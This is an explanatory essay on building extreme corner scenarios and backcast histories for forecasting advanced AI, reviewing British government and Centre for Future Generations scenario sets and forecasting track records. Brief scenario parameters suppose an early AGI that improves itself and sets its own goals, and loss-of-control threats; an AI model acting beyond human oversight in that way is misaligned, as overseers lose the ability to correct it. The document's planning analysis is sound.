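# Choosing extreme corner scenarios for long-range forecasting of advanced AI

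## What are extreme corner scenarios, and why use them for AI?

Extreme corner scenarios describe possible futures in which each major uncertainty has gone as far as the forecasters think it could go. To build a set, forecasters pick a few factors they expect to shape the future, fix a lowest and a highest value for each, and combine those values. They keep some of the combinations and write an account of how the world arrived at each one. Planners have used similar methods since the Cold War, first in nuclear strategy and then in the oil business. Several groups now apply them to advanced AI, which roughly means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

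### Two drivers, four corners

Suppose a team thinking about AI in 2040 chooses two *drivers*, factors whose course is uncertain and which the team expects to shape the future strongly. The first is the pace of progress. The second is the concentration of control, which the team measures as the largest developer's share of the world's AI computing power.

Each driver needs two *endpoints*, the lowest and highest values that the team will allow. For pace, the low endpoint might be that AI systems in 2040 can do little that those of 2026 could not, and the high endpoint that AI systems carry out all AI research by 2030. For concentration, the team might allow shares from 5 percent to 95 percent. The two endpoints should differ in only one respect, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. In its instructions for building scenarios, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses "Rapid,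 equitable adoption" and "Slow, uneven adoption" as the endpoints for the pace of AI adoption. That axis leaves out adoption that is both rapid and uneven, which is surely possible.

A *corner* is a combination in which every driver sits at one of its endpoints. Two drivers give four:

| | Largest developer holds 5 percent | Largest developer holds 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Many firms sell similar, familiar tools | One firm runs a mature technology, much like a utility |
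| **Fast progress** | Many firms and states run systems that outdo human researchers | One developer alone commands such systems |

The name comes from geometry. If pace is on one axis of a graph and concentration is on the other, all the combinations between the endpoints fill a square, called the *driver space*. The four extreme combinations are its corners, and every other point belongs to the *interior*. Unlike in mathematics, the interior here includes the edges of the square. For example, a world with the fastest progress in which the largest developer holds 40 percent counts as interior because concentration lies between its endpoints.

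The team studies the drivers to learn about *outcomes*, which are quantities that depend on the drivers, such as the wages of office workers in 2040 or the chance of a catastrophe.

A corner describes a single point in time, so the team also writes a *backcast history*, an account that starts from the stated future and works back to the present. For example, the corner with fast progress under one developer might have a single company holding 95 percent of AI computing in 2040. Its rivals must then have failed, sold up or lost access to chips, say by 2035. Governments must have allowed or ordered the mergers, perhaps around 2032. They would hardly have done so unless the leader had automated its research by 2030 and turned a lead of months into one that nobody could close. In a forward history, the team would start from today and work out what follows in each period, without fixing the end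 state.

Each added driver doubles the number of corners, so *n* drivers give 2ⁿ corners. Five drivers give 32 and nine give 512. A team that wrote one history a week would need almost ten years to cover all 512. Teams therefore develop only a few corners, called the *corner set*. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started one study with nine yes-or-no factors and ended with five scenarios.

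The number of non-corner combinations grows even faster than the number of corners as drivers are added. If each driver can take one middle value as well as its two extremes, two drivers give nine combinations, four of which are corners. With nine drivers, 512 of the 19,683 combinations are corners, or less than 3 percent.

### Where the parts come from

Planners wrote scenarios as sequences of events before they arranged them in a grid. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, became known in the 1950s for reasoning publicly about how a nuclear war might go. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, quote Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 definition of a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events leading to a possible future". That definition doesn't require extremes, or even more than one scenario. Also in 1967, the oil company Shell began a study of the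 year 2000, and by 1972 it had made scenarios part of its regular planning.

Shell and the Global Business Network, a consultancy that Peter Schwartz helped to found, developed the grid. As in the example above, forecasters choose two uncertainties, name the opposite poles of each, and develop the four combinations into stories. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, credit the grid to Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, and its popularity to later books, above all Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Spaniol and Rowland trace the spread of the two-by-two form to that book's appendix. Teachers could demonstrate the grid quickly, clients remembered the results, and it suited any subject.

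Those are good reasons for a consultant to like the method, but they have little to do with whether the four corners are the right futures to study. Bishop and colleagues counted more than two dozen scenario techniques and regretted that most practitioners knew only this one. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that interpretations of the matrix vary significantly even within a single school of scenario planning.

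Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst draws a column for each uncertainty, lists any number of possible values in it, and forms a scenario by taking one value from every column. Bishop and colleagues treat the two-axis matrix as a special case with two columns of two entries. Five columns of three entries give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes two larger AI studies, one of European competition law whose five factors yield 486 combinations and one of AI risk whose fourteen factors yield 15,116,544.

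The competition-law study varied its factors one at a time, because nobody could assess a policy against 486 futures by hand. Convergence Analysis objects that this approach misses the effects of combinations. For example, someone might generally prefer human-level AI in twenty years to human-level AI in five, and easy technical safety to hard. But if safety is easy, the earlier date may be better, since early AI could then bring large benefits at little risk.

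Extreme corner scenarios for AI bring together a list of drivers from morphological analysis, opposite poles from the matrix, and a story in Kahn's style. The method for writing the story is the least developed of the three. Bishop and colleagues remark that most techniques offer very little guidance on writing one and focus instead on generating the combination it starts from.

### Why not simply forecast?

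Forecasters of advanced AI mostly can't check their predictions the next day, as weather forecasters can. The fullest recent account of their position is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) that language models drafted and the human researchers checked and revised. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. The arrival of AGI is a single event that had not happened when the review was written, so nobody had a track record of predicting it. Forecasters get faster feedback on narrower questions, because developers release new models every few weeks and models often reach top scores on a new test within two years. But skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting the state of the world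 in 2040.

Precedents are also scarce. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases, but Convergence Analysis notes that many questions about AI catastrophe have no clear class of similar cases. It also cites a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which the crowd's predictions were only slightly better than chance, though an analysis of other AI questions had more favorable results.

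Forecasts of advanced AI also disagree. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The first question concerns what machines could do and the second what the economy would adopt, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by that difference alone. Disagreement can also persist after long discussion. In a tournament on existential risk, domain experts and forecasters with proven records argued for months about the danger from AI and ended far apart.

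Experts can disagree widely even on a fairly precise question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only a 30 percent chance.

Sarma and colleagues find that, as of 2026, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They take this shared direction seriously but put little trust in any particular year, because small teams built the influential models, outsiders have not systematically replicated them, and modest changes to their inputs can shift the answer by decades. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, by picking futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding and working out what each would require of them, much as defence ministries plan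 for a war without first agreeing on its probability.

Britain's pandemic planning shows the mistake this advice is meant to prevent. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Britain prepared for influenza but then faced COVID-19, which spread through people without symptoms. The forecast of a pandemic was reasonable, but the preparations were too specific to influenza.

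All this is a case against relying on a single forecast. It is a weaker case for scenarios than their advocates sometimes suggest, because scenario makers consult the same divided experts, lack the same feedback, and still have to judge which drivers matter and how far each could go. The RAND review discusses scenario analysis itself only in a short appendix passage, which reports no test of accuracy but does describe a dispute over detailed scenarios. Supporters value the detail because critics must say which step seems implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole.

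### Stretching and bounding

People make two quite different claims for a set of extreme scenarios, and they often run them together.

*Stretching* is the claim that extremes widen the range of futures people consider and expose weaknesses in their plans. *Bounding* is the claim that every plausible outcome lies between the lowest and the highest outcome in the corner set. In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the outcome at a combination *x* of driver values, and let *C* be the corner set. Bounding says that for every plausible *x*,

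min *f*(*c*) ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ max *f*(*c*), with *c* ranging over *C*.

Corner scenarios can stretch the thinking of the people who use them without bounding what could happen in the world. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent under slow progress with many developers, 2 percent under slow progress with one, 10 percent under fast progress with many and 8 percent under fast progress with one. The four corners then run from 1 to 10 percent. Now suppose there is fast progress with two developers, each holding 45 percent of the computing power and skipping safety tests for fear of the other. If the chance of catastrophe there is 25 percent, the corners have failed to bound the risk, even though the team developed all four and set the endpoints wide enough to include this case.

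The same four corners could still be useful for testing plans. For example, a government might plan to have one agency inspect every powerful model before release. The plan looks sensible when there is one developer, but with fast progress and many developers, the agency would receive more applications than it could review. The government can use that finding at once, and the 25 percent in the interior doesn't change it.

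Mengesha and colleagues use corners this way. For each of four threats, including loss of control over AI and AI-enabled cyberattacks, they take all eight combinations of three two-valued factors, such as whether the harm is intended. They choose scenarios for variety, regardless of likelihood, and where several fit a combination they prefer the more severe. Then they ask which government capabilities each scenario would call for. In their pilot, which rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, the response to some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. They treat their results as tentative, but the exercise needs no probabilities or bounds, and they don't claim that their scenarios are representative.

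If a plan fails at a corner that is at all plausible, it has a weakness, but passing at every corner shows only that it works at the corners. Concluding that it will also work in between requires something very like bounding, applied to the plan's performance.

Scenario makers tend to claim only that scenarios stretch people's thinking. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin surveys the available tools and concludes that none reliably predicts the future of AI, though they can expand the range of futures that people consider. CFG's *The future of AI* presents its scenarios as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for policy. A stronger claim can appear when others summarise the work. The website AI World repeats CFG's phrase about jumping-off points, but in the next sentence it describes the five scenarios as a way to "capture the range of possible futures".

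*AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the UK Government Office for Science, rightly warns in its foreword that its scenarios are not predictions and that the future may involve elements of all of them. But readers may well take this to mean a moderate future, with wages or risks somewhere between those in the scenarios. The world with two evenly matched developers described above is also a mixture, halfway between one developer and many, and it is more dangerous than any of the four corners.

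## How are the drivers, their extremes and the final scenarios chosen?

Two teams, one in the British government and one at a European think tank, have described how they chose their drivers, endpoints and scenarios in enough detail for an outsider to retrace the work. Both used formal rules to discard some combinations but relied mostly on informal judgement.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

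GO-Science built its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. With advice from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties about AI in 2030, such as limits on computing power, public sentiment and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five drivers: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each driver, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes. At the low end of capability, AI systems improve gradually and still only respond to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI improves itself and sets its own goals.

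Grouping the 27 uncertainties into five drivers cut far more combinations than any later step. With two extremes for each uncertainty, there would have been 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million, whereas five drivers have 32 corners. But grouping also means that each extreme combines several conditions. "Open access" combines small start-ups, open-source models, low computing requirements and a plentiful supply of chips and data. "Higher use" combines heavy use of AI with a public that feels good about it, so the axis leaves out a future in which people use AI all day and resent it, though such a future is easy to imagine. GO-Science calls its axes "an unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to keep the number of combinations manageable.

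The team then ran a *consistency check*, a test of which driver values can occur together. Five drivers with two endpoints each have ten values. Each value can be paired with eight values from the other drivers, which makes 40 pairs to judge, counting each pair once. Rejecting a pair removes the eight corners that contain it, because the other three drivers can combine in 2³ ways. For example, deciding that open access rules out high safety would remove every corner that has both.

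GO-Science reduced the 32 corners to 13 in this way. Its methodology chapter doesn't list the pairs it rejected, but it may have eliminated the other 19 corners by rejecting only a few. Four rejected pairs leave exactly 13 corners if they form a chain in which each pair shares one value with the next.

Experts voted on the remaining 13 scenarios to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. A vote is an odd way to get diversity, because people who vote for scenarios one at a time can easily end up with five that resemble each other.

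The team also deliberately excluded any future that was largely benign. It wanted to test policies, so it assumed no new action by the British government, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action. As a result, none of the five finished scenarios comes close to high global cooperation, although that was one of the ten original endpoints. GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each driver, and the scores for global cooperation are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

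### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then kept nine that it judged to be as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped factors that matter mainly through their effect on the nine, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which would disrupt chip supplies and intensify the rivalry between China and the United States. It also dropped factors that mostly follow from the nine, such as job losses.

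The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the 2023 set, takes the opposite approach to jobs. It makes labour displacement a sixth driver, to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects employment. That separation is useful, but the scenario writer then has to assume how many jobs are lost, so the scenarios can't help anyone work out how capability or adoption affects employment.

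The Centre turned each of its nine factors into a question with a threshold:

| Factor | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably performs tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even where humans can no longer judge its work |
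| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | The public can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
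| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding limit on AI development |

GO-Science's 32 corners are points at the edge of what it considered plausible, whereas the Centre's yes-or-no questions divide each range in two at a threshold. The Centre's approach has the advantage that, if the definitions are sharp, every possible future belongs to exactly one of the 512 combinations. But a story has to be about one particular future, and "clear front-runner" covers a lead of thirteen months as well as a lead of ten years, so the writer must still decide how far ahead the leader is.

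### What the Centre's exclusions do

To reduce the 512 combinations, the Centre for Future Generations looked at its factors in pairs and triplets and discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It lists four exclusions. Applied one after another, they have these effects:

| Exclusion | The Centre's reason | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research and no scalable alignment | Alignment is a less critical concern if AI doesn't become highly capable | 384 |
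| US–China rivalry without automated AI research | Governments would probably not race without it | 320 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a safety agreement | The two leads contradict each other | 280 |
| Powerful open-weight models, paired with one value of guardrails | Futures with misuse matter more for policy | 210 |

The exclusions leave five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry. They also leave seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, and three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails. No exclusion affects useful agents, which can be yes or no, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

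The Centre first applied four rules, which cut the number of combinations by a factor of about two and a half. It then used its judgement to cut the remaining combinations by a factor of about twenty, leaving about ten narratives.

More rules of the same sort would still have left many combinations. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI triples the speed of AI research but can't reliably do the multi-step tasks of an ordinary office job. In 48, the United States and China have both accepted a binding limit on AI development but are still racing each other for a decisive advantage. Removing both groups, which overlap, would still leave 102.

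So the Centre grouped combinations by story. It asked which states of the world a policymaker had to see, and then whether changing another factor would alter a story's implications. For example, if policymakers would face the same decisions in a race between the United States and China with or without open-weight models, one scenario can cover both. This approach is sensible, but another team could easily have grouped the same 210 combinations differently.

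The Centre had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but outside experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings. It finished with five core scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. Although the Centre considered nine factors and 512 combinations, it introduces the scenarios using only two variables, much like the familiar two-by-two grid. These are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate.

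The individual exclusions deserve a closer look, because a small slip in a rule can remove a large part of the driver space.

Taken literally, the rule on alignment excludes every future in which humans still do most AI research and alignment remains unsolved, which was the state of the world when the Centre finished its work. The Centre probably meant to merge futures that it thought had no important differences. But if alignment makes little difference without automated research, keeping the futures in which nobody has solved it would have been more natural.

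In explaining the rule on leads, the Centre describes a narrow US lead as one of at least a year, the reverse of its own definition. The exclusion makes sense only with the original definition, since an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. Even with that definition, the rule excludes too much. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead, the leading American developer would be "less than 1 year ahead" of it, so the rule would discard that future too, unless there was a safety agreement.

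The Centre's explanation doesn't match the code for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Centre writes that it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, though it doesn't consider them unlikely. The code instead leaves out futures that combine open models with inadequate guardrails, where misuse is most likely. The Centre surely meant what it wrote in the explanation, since one of the endings, Decentralised Mayhem, is about people who strip the safeguards from an open model and use it for mass hacking. Either rule leaves 210 combinations, but 70 of them are different.

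The rule on rivalry is a debatable claim about how governments behave. In the British update, the Open Frontier scenario combines slow AI progress with rival American and Chinese blocs, export controls and frequent cyberattacks between states. Those conditions fall short of the giant state projects in the Centre's definition, but they show that another careful team expected serious rivalry even if progress slowed.

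All these rules share a limitation. A consistency check gives a pair of values a pass or a fail, so "unlikely" and "impossible" have the same effect. (Cross-impact balance analysis, a more elaborate technique, scores how strongly each value favours or hinders the others.)

### The finished scenarios are not corners

The Government Office for Science gives each of its 2026 scenarios a score from 1 to 5 on six drivers. A high score for distribution means that many developers compete and access is cheap and open, and a high score for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers. These are the scores in the headings of the narratives, from which the descriptions of the accompanying charts sometimes differ slightly:

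| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation | Scores of 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

None of the five scenarios is a corner, because none has all six drivers at an endpoint. Take-Off comes closest with four. Slow Burn has only three, although its name suggests the low extreme. Of the 30 scores, 14 are endpoints, and choosing each score from 1 to 5 at random would give 12 on average.

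The 2023 set was only slightly more extreme, with 13 of its 25 scores at endpoints and again no scenario at a corner. GO-Science used the corners to choose its scenarios, then moved away from them as it wrote and restored the detail that the two-way split had removed. That probably made the scenarios more believable, but it also means they don't mark the outer limits of the driver space.

How the update combines scores matters as much as how extreme they are. In the 2026 set, only Take-Off has the highest capability, and it also has the lowest security. The 2023 set had two scenarios with top capability, one scoring 1 for safety and the other 4, so a minister could compare them and ask what difference safety makes when AI is very powerful. The 2026 set doesn't allow that comparison, so readers may be tempted to blame capability for harms that come from poor security.

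The treatment of adoption has changed in a similar way. The Government Office for Science says its new scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but concedes that laws, costs or public attitudes could keep adoption low even if capability is high. The 2023 set included such a future, with a score of 5 for capability and 2 for use.

The newer set covers more in other respects. Each of its twelve endpoints appears in at least one scenario, while the 2023 set had no scenario at the low end of use or the high end of cooperation. The office added Augmented Growth, which has high cooperation, to balance risks with opportunities.

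### Where the endpoints go

The Government Office for Science says its endpoints mark the ends of what it considers plausible for 2030, given where AI stood in 2026, and aren't absolute limits. A score of 1 for capability still means systems much more capable than those of 2026. The lowest adoption is still widespread use, because so many people already use AI. Some malicious use remains even with the highest security, since nobody could prevent all of it.

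Absolute limits make poor extremes, even though nothing could ever pass them. Some drivers have no natural maximum. Nobody knows, for example, how fast AI could improve. Other drivers, such as market share, do have limits at 0 and 100 percent, but a minister would learn nothing from a scenario in which nobody uses AI in 2030.

Relative endpoints go out of date. In 2023 the low end of capability was a system that answers requests under human oversight. In 2026 that was no longer a plausible future, so the low end became a system that automates many digital tasks.

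"Plausible" is also a vague instruction. One team may exclude anything with less than a 20 percent chance and another anything with less than 1 percent, and both will call the result the plausible range. It is clearer to attach a probability to each endpoint. For example, a team could set the fast end of AI progress at a level it thinks has a 10 percent chance of being reached or exceeded. Other people could then dispute that number, and over many such 10 percent judgements, anyone could check whether about one in ten came true.

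The range of dates a team gets depends on whom it asks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the ranges that participants gave in 2022, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the date when an advanced AI system arrives. The system had to pass a long and demanding conversation test and do well at answering questions, programming and learning a video game. The typical range was 2035 to 2120 among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and 2029 to 2097 among experts. A team would therefore set its earliest plausible date six years later if it relied on the superforecasters rather than the experts.

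The wording of a question also affects forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the same question differently can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Hadshar found that people may also give inconsistent answers. About 26 percent of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, and the two extra years can't explain much of that difference.

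### How often reality falls outside the range

Hadshar's figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the contest mentioned earlier in which months of argument among 169 participants left the two sides far apart on AI. Some of its shorter-range questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compares the forecasts with what happened on 38 of the 172 questions.

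AI progressed faster than most participants had expected. Experts in the field forecast this better than superforecasters, but they still gave less than even odds to the results that AI systems achieved on three tests. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems, superforecasters had given the result a 9.3 percent chance and experts 21.4 percent. The figures were 7.2 and 25 percent for MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to postgraduate level, and 20.1 and 43.5 percent for QuALITY, a reading test. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

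Suppose a scenario team in 2022 had set its fast endpoint where superforecasters saw a 10 percent chance of progress going that far. If the published figures are the chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred, AI would have passed that endpoint on three of the four questions. Had the team used the experts' forecasts instead, AI would have passed it only on the Olympiad question. The four questions cover the same technology over the same few years, so they are not independent tests, and one underlying surprise could explain all the results. But a scenario team usually covers only one technology and one period too, so one such surprise could be enough to push progress past its endpoints.

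Some of the ranges were also very narrow. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares the tournament's forecasts with the assumptions of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. For the yearly growth in spending on AI training, the superforecasters' 90 percent range ran from 6.4 to 11 percent, while Epoch's range, at only 80 percent confidence, ran from 34 to 91.4 percent. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament's forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong when the summary appeared, and the best estimate at the time of how much computation a dollar buys was outside the tournament's 90 percent range.

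An earlier contest had a similar result. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that forecasters in 2021 underestimated how well AI would do one year later on tests including MATH and MMLU, and that the true results lay in the far upper tail of their predictions. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much.

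Forecasts of AI are not always too timid. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people, most of them expecting very fast progress, made forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the median was 88 percent, several points too high. The same people underestimated the combined yearly revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. On one test of AI research skills, some predicted scores above the maximum, apparently without checking what the maximum was.

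Progress can also be slower than a scenario predicts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed story of very rapid progress that they helped write. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. That is roughly the right gap for a fast endpoint, since actual progress should fall short of it, but not by much.

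Progress can also be slower than forecasters expect. In the tournament, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. A team that had learned only that forecasters are too cautious about technology would have moved its endpoints for carbon capture in the wrong direction.

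The practical lesson is to widen ranges at both ends and, for AI capability, to be especially suspicious of the fast end. We can't tell from the record how much wider the ranges should be. Most of these people were giving probabilities, so it's reasonable to hope that a team looking for extremes will go further than a forecaster who wants a good score, but evidence about forecasters doesn't show that scenario teams do.

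Choosing better experts may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risk, so recent accuracy is a poor guide to whose range for 2040 to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing correction is far off, and any correction to a scenario maker's endpoint for 2040 is years away.

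### How likely is a corner?

Suppose a team chooses five independent drivers and sets two endpoints for each, one at either extreme, so that the driver has a 10 percent chance of going at least that far in each direction. Each driver then has a 20 percent chance of being extreme. A future counts as a corner here if all five drivers reach or pass an endpoint.

The chance that the future matches a given corner is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. There are 32 corners, so the chance that it matches any of them is 1 in 3,125. Five scenarios, each at a different corner, would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of including the one that happens.

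There is still a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one driver is extreme. The most likely case is that exactly one is, which has a 41 percent chance. Someone who wants to prepare for a typical surprise should therefore picture a world with one extreme driver and four ordinary ones, which a set of corners doesn't include.

Real drivers are not independent. More capable AI probably leads to more adoption, and an arms race probably reduces safety. To show the effect of this dependence, the table below labels the ends of each driver so that the high ends tend to occur together. The middle column assumes that the drivers follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables), with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The last column assumes that a single hidden cause moves all five drivers in step.

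| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five drivers high | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 170 | 1 in 10 |
| Any corner | 0.032% | about 1.2% | 20% |
| At least one extreme driver | 67% | about 57% | 20% |

A moderate correlation between the drivers makes the all-high and all-low corners each about 600 times as likely as under independence, and together they account for nearly all the probability in the second row. Most mixed corners become less likely. With a correlation of 0.5, a corner with four drivers high and one low has a chance of roughly 1 in 650,000, well below its chance under independence.

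This gives some support to consistency checks, which look for corners where the values belong together. It also exposes a tension in the Centre's method. Independent factors are attractive because each one adds something new to the set, but the more independent they are, the less likely they are to all reach extremes at once. If the drivers are strongly correlated, a few corners become fairly likely, but one or two drivers could then describe most of the variation. The Centre's own combinations avoid the worst of this because its thresholds divide the whole range, so the 512 combinations cover all the probability and have an average chance of about 0.2 percent each.

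Overconfidence also changes the figures. If a team believes that its endpoints have 10 percent tails but the true figure is 25 percent, each independent driver reaches or passes an endpoint half the time. The chance of a named corner then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of landing at any corner rises to about 3 percent. The chance that at least one driver reaches or passes an endpoint is 97 percent.

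## How is a history written backwards from a chosen future?

To write a backcast history of a corner, a team has to ask at each stage what must have come before.

### The procedure

1. Fix the end state. The team states the value of every driver at the final date, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given world matches.
2. List what must be true shortly before the end state.
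3. Treat that earlier state as the new end state, and repeat until the chain reaches the present.
4. Date the steps, leaving enough time for slow things such as building power stations or ratifying treaties.
5. Mark the branch points, the moments at which events could have gone another way and led to a different future.
6. Check the first step against known facts. If it depends on something that is false today, at least one later step has to change.

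*Backcasting* (2024), a worksheet in the British government's Futures Toolkit, describes a similar exercise that takes four and a half hours. Participants compare the present with a preferred future under headings such as politics, economics and technology. They then build a timeline from the future back to today and pick out the critical events. They use coloured dots to mark whether each event is wholly, partly or not at all within their control. A group may find that it can't reach the future it wanted, which is a valid result according to the worksheet.

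The hard part of the procedure is deciding which steps must happen. A company can't hold 95 percent of the world's AI computing power without getting the chips, so that end state can't be more likely than one company getting them. But the company could get them by buying its rivals, outbidding them or getting help from a government. If the history has it buying its rivals, the writer chose that step, and a low chance of mergers doesn't limit the chance of the end state. It helps to record next to each step whether it is necessary or chosen, because the two look the same in a finished story.

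Groups also skip steps. A facilitator writing for the Association of Professional Futurists describes participants whose histories have people conspiring in a beer hall one year and seizing power the next, or who write about the end state as if it had always existed.

### Fast progress with many developers

The opening example had a corner with fast progress and widely spread control. AI systems carry out all AI research by 2030, and in 2040 the largest developer holds 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. There must then be at least 20 developers. For illustration, suppose that the largest developer holds 25 percent until 2032 and that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year. One possible backcast is:

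| Date | What is true | What this needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | At least 20 developers run systems that outdo human researchers, and none has more than 5 percent of AI computing power | A decade in which no leader pulled away |
| 2036 | The largest developer's share is down to about 11 percent | A reason for the leader to buy fewer chips than it could afford |
| 2032 | The main governments cap every developer's share and inspect data centres | Governments that each doubt their own side would win a race |
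| 2030 | Developers in several countries automate AI research within weeks of one another | New methods that reach rivals in weeks |
| 2028 | A dozen or more developers have the chips and engineers to copy a new method at once | Chip makers willing and allowed to sell to all of them |
| 2026 | The present | Facts that the team can look up |

The history includes a cap on shares because the leading developer would hardly choose to grow as slowly as this future requires. From 2032 to 2040 the world's stock grows 256-fold, or 100 percent a year. If the leader's share falls from a quarter to a twentieth, its own stock grows only about 51-fold, or 64 percent a year. So for eight years the developer with perhaps the best systems and the most money expands more slowly than its rivals. A writer who simply announced that control had "spread" might never notice that this needs explaining.

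The history may not need a cap. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that extra computing power often brings only small gains in the ability to predict and outmanoeuvre others, because many problems get steeply harder as they get larger. An agent would then need an overwhelming advantage in computing to dominate the rest. If he is right, the leader might buy chips less eagerly even without a cap. But Takahashi also describes how a lucky, temporary lead could become permanent if the leader exploits it before the others catch up. He also assumes from the start that new technology spreads at a constant rate, and this corner depends heavily on that assumption.

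The speed of copying matters more as research gets faster. Suppose AI systems make research ten times as fast. A developer six months behind the leader is then five years behind, measured in progress at the old pace. To keep the gap to six months of progress at the old pace, rivals would have to copy each advance in about 18 days. So in the table, methods have to spread in weeks by 2030. The history still has to include an explanation of how they spread, whether through theft, open publication or staff who change jobs.

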